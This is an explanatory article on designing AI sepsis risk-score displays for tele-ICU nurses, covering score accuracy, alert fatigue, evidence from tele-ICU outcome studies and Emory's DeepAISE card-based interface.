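# Designing AI risk-score interfaces for tele-ICU staff

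## Tele-ICUs, risk scores and clinical decision support

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital department for people whose organs are failing or may soon fail. A tele-ICU is a remote centre whose nurses and physicians monitor ICU patients, often in several hospitals at once, and advise or assist the bedside team. Each remote nurse covers far more patients than a bedside nurse does, so some centres use software that computes a risk score for every patient. The score uses patient data to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis within a stated time.

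Such software is a form of clinical decision support (CDS), which gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice when they are making a decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) repeats an official list of CDS tools that includes alerts, reminders, order sets, data summaries and diagnostic aids. A risk score fits awkwardly among these tools because it concerns something that has not happened yet, so a clinician who looks at the patient when the score rises may find nothing wrong.

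### The remote centre and the bedside team

The American Telemedicine Association defines a tele-ICU as "a network of audiovisual communication and computer systems" that supports collaborative care of the critically ill. *Telemedicine in Intensive Care Units* (Guinemer, Boeker and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 25 studies. Of these, 19 used a central command centre and five used a decentralised arrangement, in which a specialist connects to one unit at a time without a coordinating hub.

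The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN, 2022) traces tele-ICUs to the 1970s, when remote consultants discussed patients with on-site staff but had no direct access to the patients or their records. The first published report of round-the-clock cover by remote intensivists (physicians who specialise in intensive care) appeared in 2000 and described a single ten-bed unit. By 2018, 26.8% of 2,816 US hospitals with ICUs reported having such a service. Early programmes employed only physicians, but most now also employ nurses and technical and administrative staff, and some employ pharmacists.

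Tele-ICU staffing varies considerably. *Operation analysis of the tele-critical care service demonstrates value delivery* describes the University of Pennsylvania's centre, where three or four nurses, a respiratory therapist and a coordinator work each 12-hour shift, and a physician joins them at night. The team covers 295 beds in seven hospitals. If every bed is full, each remote nurse covers 74 to 98 patients, compared with two for a bedside nurse. *An evaluation of the impact of the implementation of the Tele-ICU* reports that one nurse at a Japanese centre is responsible for up to 50 patients.

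Tele-ICU staff can look into a room by video, but most of their information arrives as data. *Impact of virtual ICU implementation on clinical outcomes* (Nguyen, Hazard and Bonavia, 2026) describes this data flow at Penn State's medical centre, where a nurse-led "virtual ICU" covers about 187 beds. Bedside monitors and the electronic health record send demographics, admissions and transfers, laboratory results, medication orders and radiology reports in a standard message format. An interface passes these data to a cloud service, which computes risk scores for respiratory failure and unstable circulation. The remote nurses see the scores on a web dashboard. When a score crosses a threshold, or the clinical picture worries them, they contact the bedside team under that unit's protocol.

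Tele-ICU staff contact the bedside team partly because even a remote physician who may write any order cannot examine an abdomen or draw blood. The other reason is that bedside physicians decide how much authority the remote team has. *Managed Critical Care* (2023) examined US records from 2014 and 2015 in which the bedside physician had set a level of remote authority for each of 82,049 patients. At the lowest level, the remote team could intervene only in an emergency. The middle level added agreed best practices, and the highest gave full authority to treat. Patients at the higher levels had greater odds of dying (an adjusted odds ratio of 1.25), but the study attributes this to physicians handing over more control of sicker patients, so the figure does not show whether remote authority helps. In some other programmes, the remote team only advises. The Japanese tele-ICU physicians write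 no orders, and in the German programme described in *The impact of an intensive care telemedicine program on weaning*, the local ICU keeps the decision and the legal responsibility for it. Guinemer and colleagues report that recent studies favour clear autonomy for the remote team, but warn that bedside nurses can receive conflicting orders unless everyone knows the rules.

In a tele-ICU, a risk score usually leads to action only if the remote nurse thinks it is worth a call and the bedside nurse or physician thinks the call is worth acting on.

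### Sepsis and the sepsis bundle

Most of the scores in the cases that follow concern sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* repeat the 2016 international definition, "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection." *The relationship between sepsis bundle delay intervals and in-hospital mortality* puts the worldwide total for 2017 at 48.9 million cases and about 11 million deaths. Delay in treatment appears to increase the risk of death. *Sepsis Bundle Compliance* cites an earlier finding that the risk rose by 9% for each additional hour between arrival in an emergency department and the first antibiotic.

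Hospitals try to shorten the delay with a sepsis bundle, a set of tests and treatments that staff should complete within fixed times once they recognise sepsis. The best-known version comes from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international guideline programme. De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues (2026), in *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, list its five parts:

- measure lactate, a substance in the blood that rises in severe illness
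- take blood cultures, if possible before antibiotics
- give broad-spectrum antibiotics
- give intravenous fluid
- start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, when the patient needs them

Giving antibiotics before taking cultures can hide the organism responsible for an infection. In one multicentre cohort, 31.4% of cultures taken before antibiotics were positive, compared with only 19.4% of those taken afterwards.

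The campaign's deadline shrank from 24 hours in 2004 to one hour in 2018, and has since loosened. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) still call for antibiotics, ideally within an hour, when sepsis is definite or probable, or when the patient may be in septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. For possible sepsis without shock, they suggest rapid investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, they suggest withholding antibiotics and monitoring the patient closely. The panel rated the evidence for all these timings as very low certainty.

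This grading complicates the design of early warnings. If a score rises hours before clear signs appear, the patient is at most a possible sepsis case, and the sensible response is usually to examine the patient and order tests. A display that recommended the whole bundle for everyone above a threshold would go further than the guidelines do.

### Computing a score and judging its accuracy

The oldest scores are sums of points. The National Early Warning Score, one of several that SCCM recommends for sepsis screening, adds points for abnormal vital signs, and a nurse can work it out on paper. Newer scores come from statistical models. Developers collect the records of past patients, mark which of them had the event and when, and let a fitting procedure choose a weight for each input. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the estimated probability is

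p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

where each x is an input, such as heart rate or the latest lactate result, and each b is its fitted weight. The result always lies between 0 and 1. More elaborate models replace the weighted sum with functions that capture trends over time and combinations of inputs, but their output is still one number, which the software recomputes as new data arrive.

Past sepsis cases are hard to mark because SCCM calls sepsis a clinical diagnosis that no single test can confirm or exclude. Developers need a rule for finding cases in old records, such as an antibiotic order and a blood culture together with signs of organ failure. Two models developed with different rules predict somewhat different things, even when both displays are labeled "sepsis".

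The software flags a patient whose risk score is above a set threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the predicted event whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold flags more of the patients who will have the event but also produces more false alarms. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.79 for predicting death with the latest version of a points score that intensive care staff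 use to grade organ failure.

The positive predictive value (PPV) is how often a flag turns out to be right. This is the figure a nurse experiences, but none of the measures above gives it. It depends heavily on how common the event is. For example, a hypothetical model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% might check 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will develop sepsis.

| | Will develop sepsis | Will not | Total |
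|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model catches 16 of the 20 patients who develop sepsis, but only 16 of its 114 flags are correct, a PPV of 14%. Most flags are false because 980 of the 1,000 patients do not develop sepsis, and the model wrongly flags a tenth of them. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were going to develop sepsis, the same model would have a PPV of 67%. A higher threshold would also raise the PPV. If it cut sensitivity to 60% and raised specificity to 97%, the PPV would double to about 29%, but the model would miss eight of the 20 cases instead of four.

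A PPV of 14% can be acceptable. A flagged patient in the example is seven times as likely to develop sepsis as the average patient, which may justify spending a few minutes on the chart. The flags are harder to justify if each one interrupts a bedside nurse who is preparing a drug. Comparing published PPVs also requires care, because some studies count patients and others count alerts, and one patient can set off many alerts.

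### Four forms of delivery

A ranked list sorts patients by score, so the user starts with those at highest risk and works down as far as time allows. It suits staff who survey many patients, and it needs no threshold. A passive display puts the score where staff can see it, in a column of the health record or on a wall monitor, and they don't have to respond. It doesn't disturb anyone, but staff can easily overlook it.

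An interruptive alert appears unprompted, and the user must answer or dismiss it before continuing. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that recommended a heart failure drug in two formats with identical content. One was an interruptive alert that appeared when a clinician entered orders, and the other was an item in the health record's sidebar that did not interrupt the clinician.

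Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving many that were false or useless, and *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* cites override rates of 49% to 96%. One explanation is overload, in which clinicians have too much information and too little time. Another, which underlies the definition quoted in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to a type of alert the more often they see it. Overload calls for less information in total, whereas desensitisation calls for fewer repeats of the same warning. The override rates come largely from prescribing alerts, and many overrides are justified, so the rates do not transfer directly to risk scores. The complaint about alerts is still general enough to be relevant, and the hospital clinicians in *Qualitative Study of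 Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* wanted fewer, less disruptive alerts that could be customised.

The remaining form is a call from a colleague who has already reviewed the score and screened out some of the false alarms. Suppose a remote nurse reviewed the 114 flags in the example, correctly dismissed 80 of the 98 false ones and kept all the true ones. The bedside team would then receive 34 calls, nearly half of them about patients who were going to develop sepsis. The caller can also explain the concern and answer questions. However, the review takes time, and the reviewer may wrongly dismiss a true case. Tele-ICUs commonly combine forms, with a list or dashboard for the remote nurse and a call for the bedside team.

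Every form carries a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), which presents the FDA's policy, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt came. Urgency makes the bias worse because it leaves no time to weigh other information, which is partly why the FDA regulates software that raises a sepsis alarm as a medical device. For a remote nurse working down a ranked list, omission is probably the greater danger, because a patient who is getting worse in a way the model does not capture will be near the bottom.

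### Fitting a score to the work

Human-factors researchers divide situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, into three levels: perception, understanding and anticipation. For example, a nurse perceives that a patient's heart rate is 118 and the lactate is rising, understands that these signs may mean infection two days after bowel surgery, and anticipates that the blood pressure could fall before morning. A risk score alone supplies only the anticipation. Unless the display also shows the values behind the score, the user has to reconstruct the first two levels from the chart.

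Workflow awareness is the degree to which an interface fits the order of staff tasks and shows what has already been done for each patient. Without it, a nurse may open the same chart three times in a shift, or call about a patient who is already on antibiotics. Actionability is the degree to which a display leads to a clear next step that the user has the authority and time to take. It depends on the user as much as on the display, so "order a lactate test" is actionable for a physician with full authority but much less so for a nurse who can only telephone.

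Nguyen and colleagues compared the early months of Penn State's virtual ICU with the same months a year later. The average stay fell from 231 to 195 hours in the surgical ICU but did not change significantly in the neurocritical care unit. They suggest that surgical patients deteriorate in ways that standard protocols can address quickly, such as bleeding or fluid shifts, and that the scores' inputs track those problems well. Neurological decline shows up more in bedside examinations and brain scans, which the scores do not capture. The surgical team may also have adopted the escalation scripts more readily. These explanations are hypotheses, since the study did not measure how staff responded to individual alerts.

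### Liking, use, care and health

Studies of these systems measure four outcomes, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the next. The first is whether staff like the interface, which researchers assess with questionnaires and usability sessions. The second is whether staff use it, which login records and response counts can show. The third is whether its use changes care, for example by bringing antibiotics forward or raising the share of patients who receive the full bundle. The fourth is whether patients are healthier as a result, with fewer deaths or less organ damage.

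A risk-score display can fail at any step between winning staff approval and improving patient outcomes. Nurses may like the screen but have no time to open it on a busy night, or they may open it regularly and find only patients whom the bedside team is already treating. A change in care may also do little if the extra treatment goes to patients who would have recovered anyway. *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* describes an example from telemedicine, the German ERIC trial, in which remote support made ICUs follow quality standards more closely without directly improving clinical outcomes.

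A shorter length of stay may mean that patients recover faster, or only that the hospital discharges them sooner. At Penn State, ICU stays shortened and in-hospital mortality fell from 33% to 25%, but with 530 patients the drop in mortality could be due to chance (p = 0.064). The study also had no control group, so other changes at the hospital during the year could account for the shorter stays.

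## The work of tele-ICU nurses and the evidence on remote monitoring

A tele-ICU nurse begins a shift by working out which of several dozen patients need attention first. In *Communication and role clarity inform TeleICU use*, Krupp, Di Martino and colleagues (2021) interviewed 13 remote nurses at the University of Pennsylvania's centre and 19 bedside nurses from surgical ICUs in one of its hospitals. One remote nurse described first checking quickly through all the patients to see who was on a ventilator and who had limits on resuscitation. The centre's software grades patients by severity, with green for stable and red for worrying. The nurse looked only briefly at green patients and spent the time saved on the others: "if somebody is a 'red' I'll delve deeper."

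Another Penn nurse, with more than 20 years at the bedside, said remote work meant trading detailed knowledge of a few patients for general knowledge of many. A risk score is useful in this job mainly because it helps a nurse decide which patients to look at.

### Rounds, alerts and calls

In late 2005, Tang, Weavind and colleagues timed seven nurses and six physicians at a tele-ICU centre on the US Gulf Coast (*Workflow in intensive care unit remote monitoring*, 2007). Four nurses at a time covered 132 beds in nine ICUs, or 33 beds each. An observer sat behind each nurse for six hours and logged every change of task on a tablet.

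The nurses spent 46% of their time monitoring patients and 30% maintaining records, much of it copying notes that bedside staff had written. Data feeds like the one at Penn State have probably removed much of this copying since then. The nurses spent only 30% of their monitoring time on rounds, in which a nurse looks through all the patients in turn, and the other 70% on individual patients who had already attracted attention. On these averages, rounds took roughly eight minutes an hour, or about three minutes per bed in a 12-hour shift.

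The nurses had 7.5 interruptions an hour, compared with 2.2 for the physicians. Most of the interruptions came from Smart Alerts, which the centre's software raised when a patient's data looked abnormal. A nurse dealt with an interruption in 45 seconds on average, so interruptions took less than six minutes an hour in total. The bigger problem, which Tang and colleagues saw often, was that clinicians failed to resume a task because they couldn't remember what they had been doing. The nurses also spoke to bedside staff only about twice an hour, while Smart Alerts arrived at least five times an hour, so most alerts cannot have led to a call, which means the nurses were already filtering them.

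Tang and colleagues also found two faults in the interface that are largely unrelated to the quality of the alerts. Each nurse worked with five unsynchronised monitors and had to find a patient again on every screen to get an overview. The software also kept no record of which patients a clinician had already reviewed, so physicians, who watched over half the beds each, relied on memory to return to the sickest ones. The study covered one centre and observed nurses only between noon and midnight, when they were busiest. Its exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the two faults do not depend on the time of day or the hospital.

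Another centre's logs show more clearly what nurses did when they contacted a unit. Anders, Woods and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of Health Information Technology Change Over Time*, sorted 1,927 logged interventions from December 2005 and October 2007 into nine categories. Five or six nurses, with an average of 15 years' experience, covered 178 patients in six ICUs. The centre had no physician by day and one at night, who covered all the patients. The table gives an example of each category and shows how its share of the log changed between the two months.

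| Type of intervention | Example from the log | Change in share |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting change | Warned a bedside nurse about very fast breathing and low oxygen | Fell |
| Detecting error | Noticed that low blood pressure came from a sedative left at a high dose | Fell |
| Targeted monitoring | Watched one patient while the bedside nurse took another to a procedure | Rose |
| Immediate risk to the patient | Told a patient to stop pulling out a breathing tube | No significant change |
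| Physician action | Tele-ICU physician read an X-ray to guide placement of a feeding tube | Rose |
| Knowledge | Confirmed that fluid could go through a port on a heart catheter | No significant change |
| Best practice | Pointed out that nobody had ordered a drug to prevent blood clots | Rose |
| Coordination | Asked the blood bank to send blood | Rose |
| Alarm management | Reported that an oxygen alarm was not working | Rose |

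Detecting change was the largest category, at 42.6% of interventions across the two months. Risk scores are meant to help with this work, but its share at this centre fell between the two months. The share of contacts that came from the ICUs rose from 8.8% to 23.5%. Anders and colleagues suggest that bedside staff had come to see the centre less as "big brother" and more as part of the unit. Two single months cannot establish a steady trend, and the nurses wrote the logs themselves. Still, a display built only for surveillance would leave out much of what these nurses did.

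The nurses passed about a quarter of the interventions on to the bedside physician and slightly more to the tele-ICU physician. Anders and colleagues conclude that replacing the nurses with less knowledgeable staff or with automation would probably make the interventions less effective. The log entries partly support this, because recognising that a sedative explains a low blood pressure takes clinical knowledge as well as a threshold.

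### Scores and alerts already on the screen

The Gulf Coast centre used the eICU system from VISICU, whose technology later became part of Philips's range. Nurses could call up live video and vital signs, the centre's own clinical record and the bedside record. They looked at live vital signs about 16 times an hour and at video about seven times. The centre that Anders and colleagues studied also had graphs of vital signs over time and alerts triggered by changes in them.

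Philips's current product line, eCareManager, also grades how ill each patient is. In the Japanese programme described in *An evaluation of the impact of the implementation of the Tele-ICU*, the software collects patient information in one place and recalculates severity in real time. Nurses there use it to look for patients who are at high risk or getting worse. Each day they also check drug doses, early feeding, mobilisation and the prevention of clots and stomach ulcers. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a version of eCareManager with a sepsis alert in two hubs that serve about 30% of its ICUs. According to *The STS case study*, remote staff who receive an alert review the patient's data before contacting the ICU.

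A hospital that adds a new sepsis score to such a system is therefore adding it to severity grades, trend alerts and perhaps a vendor's sepsis alert, and these can disagree. For example, the existing software may show a patient as green while the new score places the same patient near the top of its list. If the new score is on a separate screen, a nurse who habitually reads little about green patients may never see the conflict. If it is beside the colour, the nurse sees the conflict but needs to know that the colour describes how ill the patient is now, while the score estimates how likely an infection is to damage the organs in the coming hours.

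Some centres have made sepsis screening a defined task for remote nurses. AACN's *Surviving Sepsis With Tele-ICU Surveillance* describes a health system that tried paper forms and then various alerts in the electronic record before it turned to its tele-ICU. AACN's *Virtual Sepsis Management* (2026) presents a programme in which remote nurses and nurse practitioners check whether alerts for sepsis and septic shock are valid and guide the bedside team through timely treatment. The programme serves emergency departments and other inpatients across several hospitals. Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, also has remote nurses who cover general wards.

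This arrangement is appealing because it takes the false alarms away from the bedside. Critical Connections' *Tele-Sepsis* (2025) says that such programmes can improve both clinical and financial outcomes. But the programmes also change who reads the alerts, how quickly someone responds, which treatments the caller recommends and how staff hand patients over. Because these change together, an improvement after such a programme starts can't be credited to the score, let alone to the way the screen presents it.

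### Studies of patient outcomes

Research on tele-ICUs as a whole has the same difficulty. An early before-and-after study at Johns Hopkins Hospital, described in a review by two Utah physicians in The Hospitalist, suggested that deaths in one surgical ICU fell by 64% after adjustment for severity. Few treatments in intensive care have an effect of that size. Of the 25 studies that Guinemer and colleagues reviewed, 19 reported on mortality, and 13 of those found a significant reduction. Twenty-one reported on length of stay, and 12 of those found a significant reduction.

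The best-known positive study, published by Craig Lilly and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2011, compared adult ICU patients before and after a tele-ICU began work. As Anders and colleagues summarise it, the tele-ICU was associated with fewer deaths, shorter hospital stays, closer adherence to best practice and fewer preventable complications. The hospital changed how its ICUs worked as well as who watched the patients, so "reengineering", the word used in the paper's title, describes the intervention better than "monitoring" would.

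Lilly's team then looked for the parts that mattered. Lilly and colleagues (2014), in *Multicenter Study of ICU Telemedicine Reengineering*, studied 118,990 patients in 56 ICUs. *Policy Considerations for National Virtual Hospitals* gives the overall result as a fall of about 20% in ICU deaths and 15% in hospital deaths. Four practices went with lower mortality and shorter stays:

- an intensivist reviewed the patient within an hour of admission
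- hospital leaders often looked at performance data
- the ICU followed best practices
- staff responded promptly to alerts

The last of these is encouraging for anyone designing an alert, but it is only an association. An ICU that answers alerts quickly may also have more staff or better management.

As with the Penn State study, other changes may explain a fall in deaths in before-and-after comparisons like these. Studies with comparison hospitals have found much smaller effects. The Hospitalist reports that Jeremy Kahn and colleagues (2016) compared hospitals served by 132 tele-ICU programmes with 389 similar hospitals that had none. The odds of death within 90 days were only 4% lower with a programme (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 0.98). When programmes were assessed individually, 12% showed a statistically significant reduction.

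The largest randomised test is TELESCOPE, which Adriano Pereira and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2024. They assigned 30 general ICUs in Brazilian public hospitals to either usual care or a telemedicine programme, in which a remote intensivist discussed the patients with the local team by video each weekday, using a structured care plan. These units also received 19 treatment protocols and a monthly performance review. None of the ICUs had previously held structured daily rounds led by an on-site intensivist, so there seemed to be plenty of room for improvement.

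It made no detectable difference. Critical Care Reviews, which summarises the trial in detail, gives these results for 15,230 patients:

| | Telemedicine | Usual care | Adjusted comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ICU stay | 8.1 days | 7.1 days | 8.2% longer (5.4% shorter to 23.8% longer) |
| Deaths in hospital | 41.6% | 40.2% | odds ratio 0.93 (0.78 to 1.12) |

The confidence intervals are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm, but they make effects close to the large ones in the early studies unlikely. Local teams accepted 74% of the remote intensivists' 151,723 recommendations, so the programme did not fail because local staff ignored it. However, rounds took place on only 68% of the eligible days.

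Pereira offers several explanations in ISGlobal's *Large Clinical Trial Calls into Question a Physician-Based Telemedicine Model* (2024). The programme centred on a physician and may have neglected nursing, physiotherapy, pharmacy and management, and some units may have lacked the staff or equipment to act on good advice. The pandemic also began during the trial, and nearly three-quarters of the patients entered the ICU after that. It isn't clear, though, why the pandemic would have affected one group more than the other.

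TELESCOPE provides little evidence about remote nurses who watch scores around the clock, because its programme had no continuous monitoring. But it shows that bedside staff can accept most of a remote team's advice without a detectable change in outcomes.

TELESCOPE 2, a follow-up trial, tests whether a broader team does better. It adds remote nursing, physiotherapy and pharmacy support and a quality management package in 25 Brazilian ICUs, which start the programme at different times in random order. The trial was planned to run from January 2024 to January 2026. The *Statistical analysis plan for a stepped-wedge cluster randomized clinical trial* appeared in October 2026, before the results. The sample size is based on an assumed reduction of 1.1 days in the average ICU stay.

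Observational results are still more favourable. *Impact of Tele-Intensive Care Units on the Clinical Outcomes* (2026) found that Brazilian COVID-19 patients had lower ICU mortality and shorter stays when a remote intensivist had discussed their cases on a larger share of days. Units that hold rounds on most days are probably better organised in other ways, so the randomised trial deserves more weight.

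### Trust and relations with the bedside team

If some programmes help and others don't, the reason may be how the ICU and remote teams work together. In *Determinants of Intensive Care Unit Telemedicine Effectiveness*, Kahn, Rak and colleagues (2019) chose ten programmes in which mortality had fallen, risen or stayed the same after telemedicine began. They spent 460 hours observing the ICUs and remote centres, and held 222 interviews and 18 focus groups.

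The researchers grouped their findings under leadership, perceived value and organisation. In the successful programmes, leaders set clear expectations and settled conflicts between the teams. The remote staff provided a consistent service that matched the ICU's needs and made contact at routine times without being intrusive. Bedside clinicians valued their help and asked for it. *ICU telemedicine why qualitative research matters*, which reports a commentary by Jessica Lee and Meeta Prasad-Kerlin, adds that in programmes with improved mortality, some nurses and physicians worked both remotely and at the bedside, and new staff received an introduction to the service.

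These are plausible reasons, but the study can't establish that they caused the results. With ten programmes, some of the differences in mortality could be due to chance, and good results might also have improved relations. Lee and Prasad-Kerlin add that all but one of the ICUs had some access to bedside intensivists, so the findings may not apply to units that have none.

Other evidence does support the emphasis on trust. In a survey of bedside nurses reported in HospiMedica's *Nurses favor the personal touch in telemedicine*, 79% thought it important to know the remote physician personally, and 61% were more likely to contact the centre if they did. Only 13% felt spied upon. The nurses interviewed at Penn described how that feeling arises. One bedside nurse would see the camera turn towards a patient and never learn what the remote team was looking at or why. A remote nurse described choosing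 words and tone carefully to avoid sounding condescending. Both groups agreed that the service gave patients useful extra protection, but bedside staff seldom called it on their own initiative.

*Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes* argues that some studies found no benefit mainly because the rates of collaboration between remote and bedside staff were only 34% to 36%. That can't be the whole explanation, since the local teams in TELESCOPE accepted most of the advice they received. The argument also comes from a team reporting success with its own programme. Still, low collaboration would limit the effect of any risk score that depends on a telephone call.

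### What the work requires of an interface

A remote nurse has about three minutes per bed for rounds in a shift, and so needs a list that shows where to start and tracks progress. The list should record who reviewed each patient and when, and what has changed since. Selecting a patient on one screen should bring up the same patient on all of them. The nurse should also be able to return to the same place in the list after an interruption, because people at the Gulf Coast centre often could not do so from memory. Tang and colleagues recommended memory aids of this kind along with more specific alerts, but a more accurate score would provide only the more specific alerts.

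The remote nurse can't examine the patient, so when a score rises, the nurse can only check the chart, monitor and camera or ask the bedside nurse. The display therefore has to show the values behind the score and how old they are. A high score based on a ten-hour-old lactate result calls for a new test, whereas one that follows an hour of falling blood pressure calls for someone at the bedside straight away.

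Tele-ICU nurses rely on the bedside team to act on their conclusions. *The electronic intensive care unit*, a dissertation on this work, compares the remote centre to air traffic control because its staff have information that the bedside team may lack, but the bedside team is at the controls. If the remote nurse calls to say only that "the sepsis score is 82", the bedside nurse may reply that the patient looks fine. Mentioning a new fever, a rising heart rate and a missing blood culture gives the bedside nurse something to check. The caller also needs a place to record the answer, so that a colleague on the next shift doesn't make the same call.

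The chart will sometimes lag behind events. A remote nurse at Penn described calling to ask whether a task was done and hearing that it was, but that nobody had documented it, which frustrated both sides. A display that reads "no antibiotics given" would lead the nurse to start such a call with an accusation, even though the software can establish only that the chart has no record of antibiotics.

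## DeepAISE at Emory: a sepsis score on patient cards

Researchers at Emory University in Atlanta designed a sepsis display for the nurses in the university's tele-ICU. It shows a score from a model named DeepAISE (Deep Artificial Intelligence Sepsis Expert). The paper *DeepAISE* (Shashikumar, Josef and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of both the model and the display.

The plan to give the score to remote staff grew out of a worry about false alarms. *Life-saving predictions from the ICU* (Eastman, 2018), an article from Emory's news service, describes an earlier model, AISE, which predicted sepsis four to 12 hours ahead but raised some false alarms. Bedside nurses and physicians already heard many beeps and warnings, so Tim Buchman, the director of Emory's critical care centre, wanted a remote team of safety officers whose main job would be to detect and evaluate threats to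 each patient.

*Leveraging the eICU database*, an undated set of slides from Emory University, shows an early version of the display. The display had a list of active patients, an alert when a score crossed a threshold, and a page for each patient with vital signs and the trend of the score. A nurse could email that page as a report. The slides show no place to record that someone had already looked at a patient, the same omission that bothered clinicians at the Gulf Coast centre. The later card screen was meant to fix this.

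### How the model computes the score

DeepAISE produces a score every hour, starting four hours after a patient enters the ICU. Its 65 features include vital signs, laboratory results and background facts such as age, type of unit and recent surgery. A recurrent neural network processes the patient's hourly data in order and carries a summary forward from each hour to the next. A heart rate of 110 can therefore affect the score differently depending on whether it has been rising or falling.

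The network's summary feeds a Weibull-Cox model, a tool from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. The model estimates a hazard, which is the rate at which sepsis begins among patients who don't yet have it:

h(t) = (ν/λ)(t/λ)^(ν−1) × e^(β·f)

Here f is the network's summary of the patient and β is a set of fitted weights. The numbers λ and ν fix how the baseline hazard changes with time. Adding up the hazard over a horizon of T hours gives the probability that the patient gets through those hours without sepsis, and the risk is one minus that probability:

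risk = 1 − e^(−(T/λ)^ν × e^(β·f))

For example, suppose (T/λ)^ν is 0.01 for a six-hour horizon. A patient whose multiplier e^(β·f) is 1 has a risk of about 1%. If the multiplier rises to 20, the risk becomes 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. The model can estimate risk for horizons from 2 to 12 hours.

To train the model, Shashikumar and colleagues needed an onset time for each past case of sepsis. They defined sepsis as a suspicion of infection, inferred from antibiotics and cultures, close in time to a two-point worsening in the SOFA score, which grades organ failure. The earlier of the two events marked the onset. In patients for whom the suspicion came first, the model was therefore predicting when a clinician would suspect infection.

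The Emory records covered 25,820 ICU patients from 2014 to 2018, of whom 1,445 developed sepsis at least four hours after admission. On a fifth of the patients, whom the researchers had held back for testing, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90 for sepsis four hours ahead. At a threshold that gave a sensitivity of 0.85, the specificity was 0.80. The figures fell as the horizon lengthened:

| Horizon | AUC | Specificity at sensitivity 0.85 |
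|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 6 hours | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 12 hours | 0.88 | 0.73 |

These were strong results in 2019, when the same group's earlier model had reached 0.85. On records from a Boston hospital, the AUC at four hours was 0.87. But the researchers retrained the model on Boston patients before testing it there, so the result supports the method but doesn't show how well the Emory version would work unchanged at another hospital.

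### What the nurses asked for

The developers collected requirements from Emory's nurses in early 2017. *DeepAISE on FHIR*, a conference abstract (Lakshman, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2018), reports a series of interviews meant to fit the design to the nurses' daily tasks. The main aims were workflow awareness, actionability, data integrity (the screen should show the same values as the health record) and uptime.

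Neither publication gives the number of nurses interviewed or quotes any of them, so it is hard to tell which parts of the screen nurses asked for and which the developers thought of themselves. Shashikumar and colleagues do list four key tasks in the tele-ICU. They don't match each task to a feature, but most of the matches are fairly clear.

| Task the nurses named | Part of the screen that supports it | What the nurse still does elsewhere |
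|---|---|---|
| Routine patient assessment | Cards in order of score, with the latest change | Checks vital signs, video and notes |
| Sepsis risk assessment | Score on the front of the card, main factors on the back | Looks up values and their times in the chart |
| Communication with the bedside team | Factors that the nurse can mention in a call | Makes the call and records the answer |
| Physician initiation of treatment | A column for patients whose treatment has begun | Waits for a physician to write the orders |

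In the last task, a physician starts the treatment, and the nurse only needs to know that it has happened. Including this step makes the list more realistic than a specification that ends with the nurse noticing a high score. It also shows that communication is the weakest part of the design. The factors can help a nurse explain a concern, but neither publication describes a place to note whom the nurse called, what the bedside team answered or when to check again.

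### Cards and columns

Each patient appears as a square card. The front shows the sepsis score and how much it has changed over the past hour. Clicking the card once turns it over to show the factors that contribute most to the score, such as temperature, heart rate and platelets. The cards are arranged in three columns, and users drag them between columns.

"Under Observation" is the working list, ranked from highest score to lowest. "Snoozed Alarms" holds patients a clinician has reviewed and judged not to need immediate action. "Treatment Initiated" holds patients who have begun sepsis treatment. A colleague can therefore learn from a card's position some of what would otherwise need a handover note.

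Lakshman and colleagues report that a visual alarm also notified staff when a patient reached a threshold, so the screen combined a ranked list with an alert. They don't mention whether a nurse had to answer the alarm before continuing.

Suppose a remote nurse sees a card near the top whose score has jumped in the past hour. The nurse turns it over, reads "temperature" and "heart rate", opens the chart and finds a new fever. The bedside nurse agrees by phone to request cultures and a lactate test. For the next hour or so, the patient doesn't fit well in any column. Leaving the card under observation would suggest that nobody has acted, snoozing it would suggest that there is nothing to do, and moving it to treatment would be premature. A fourth column for patients awaiting an answer or a result would have covered this stage, when much of a remote nurse's follow-up probably takes place.

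The treatment column solves a problem that didn't arise in the accuracy tests, where a patient's record ended when sepsis began. On a live screen, patients keep receiving scores after that point, and those scores will often be high. Without the column, patients whom the bedside team is already treating could fill the top of the list. However, the column's accuracy depends on staff moving the cards. A bedside team could start antibiotics without the remote nurse hearing of it, and the card would stay in the wrong place until someone checked the chart.

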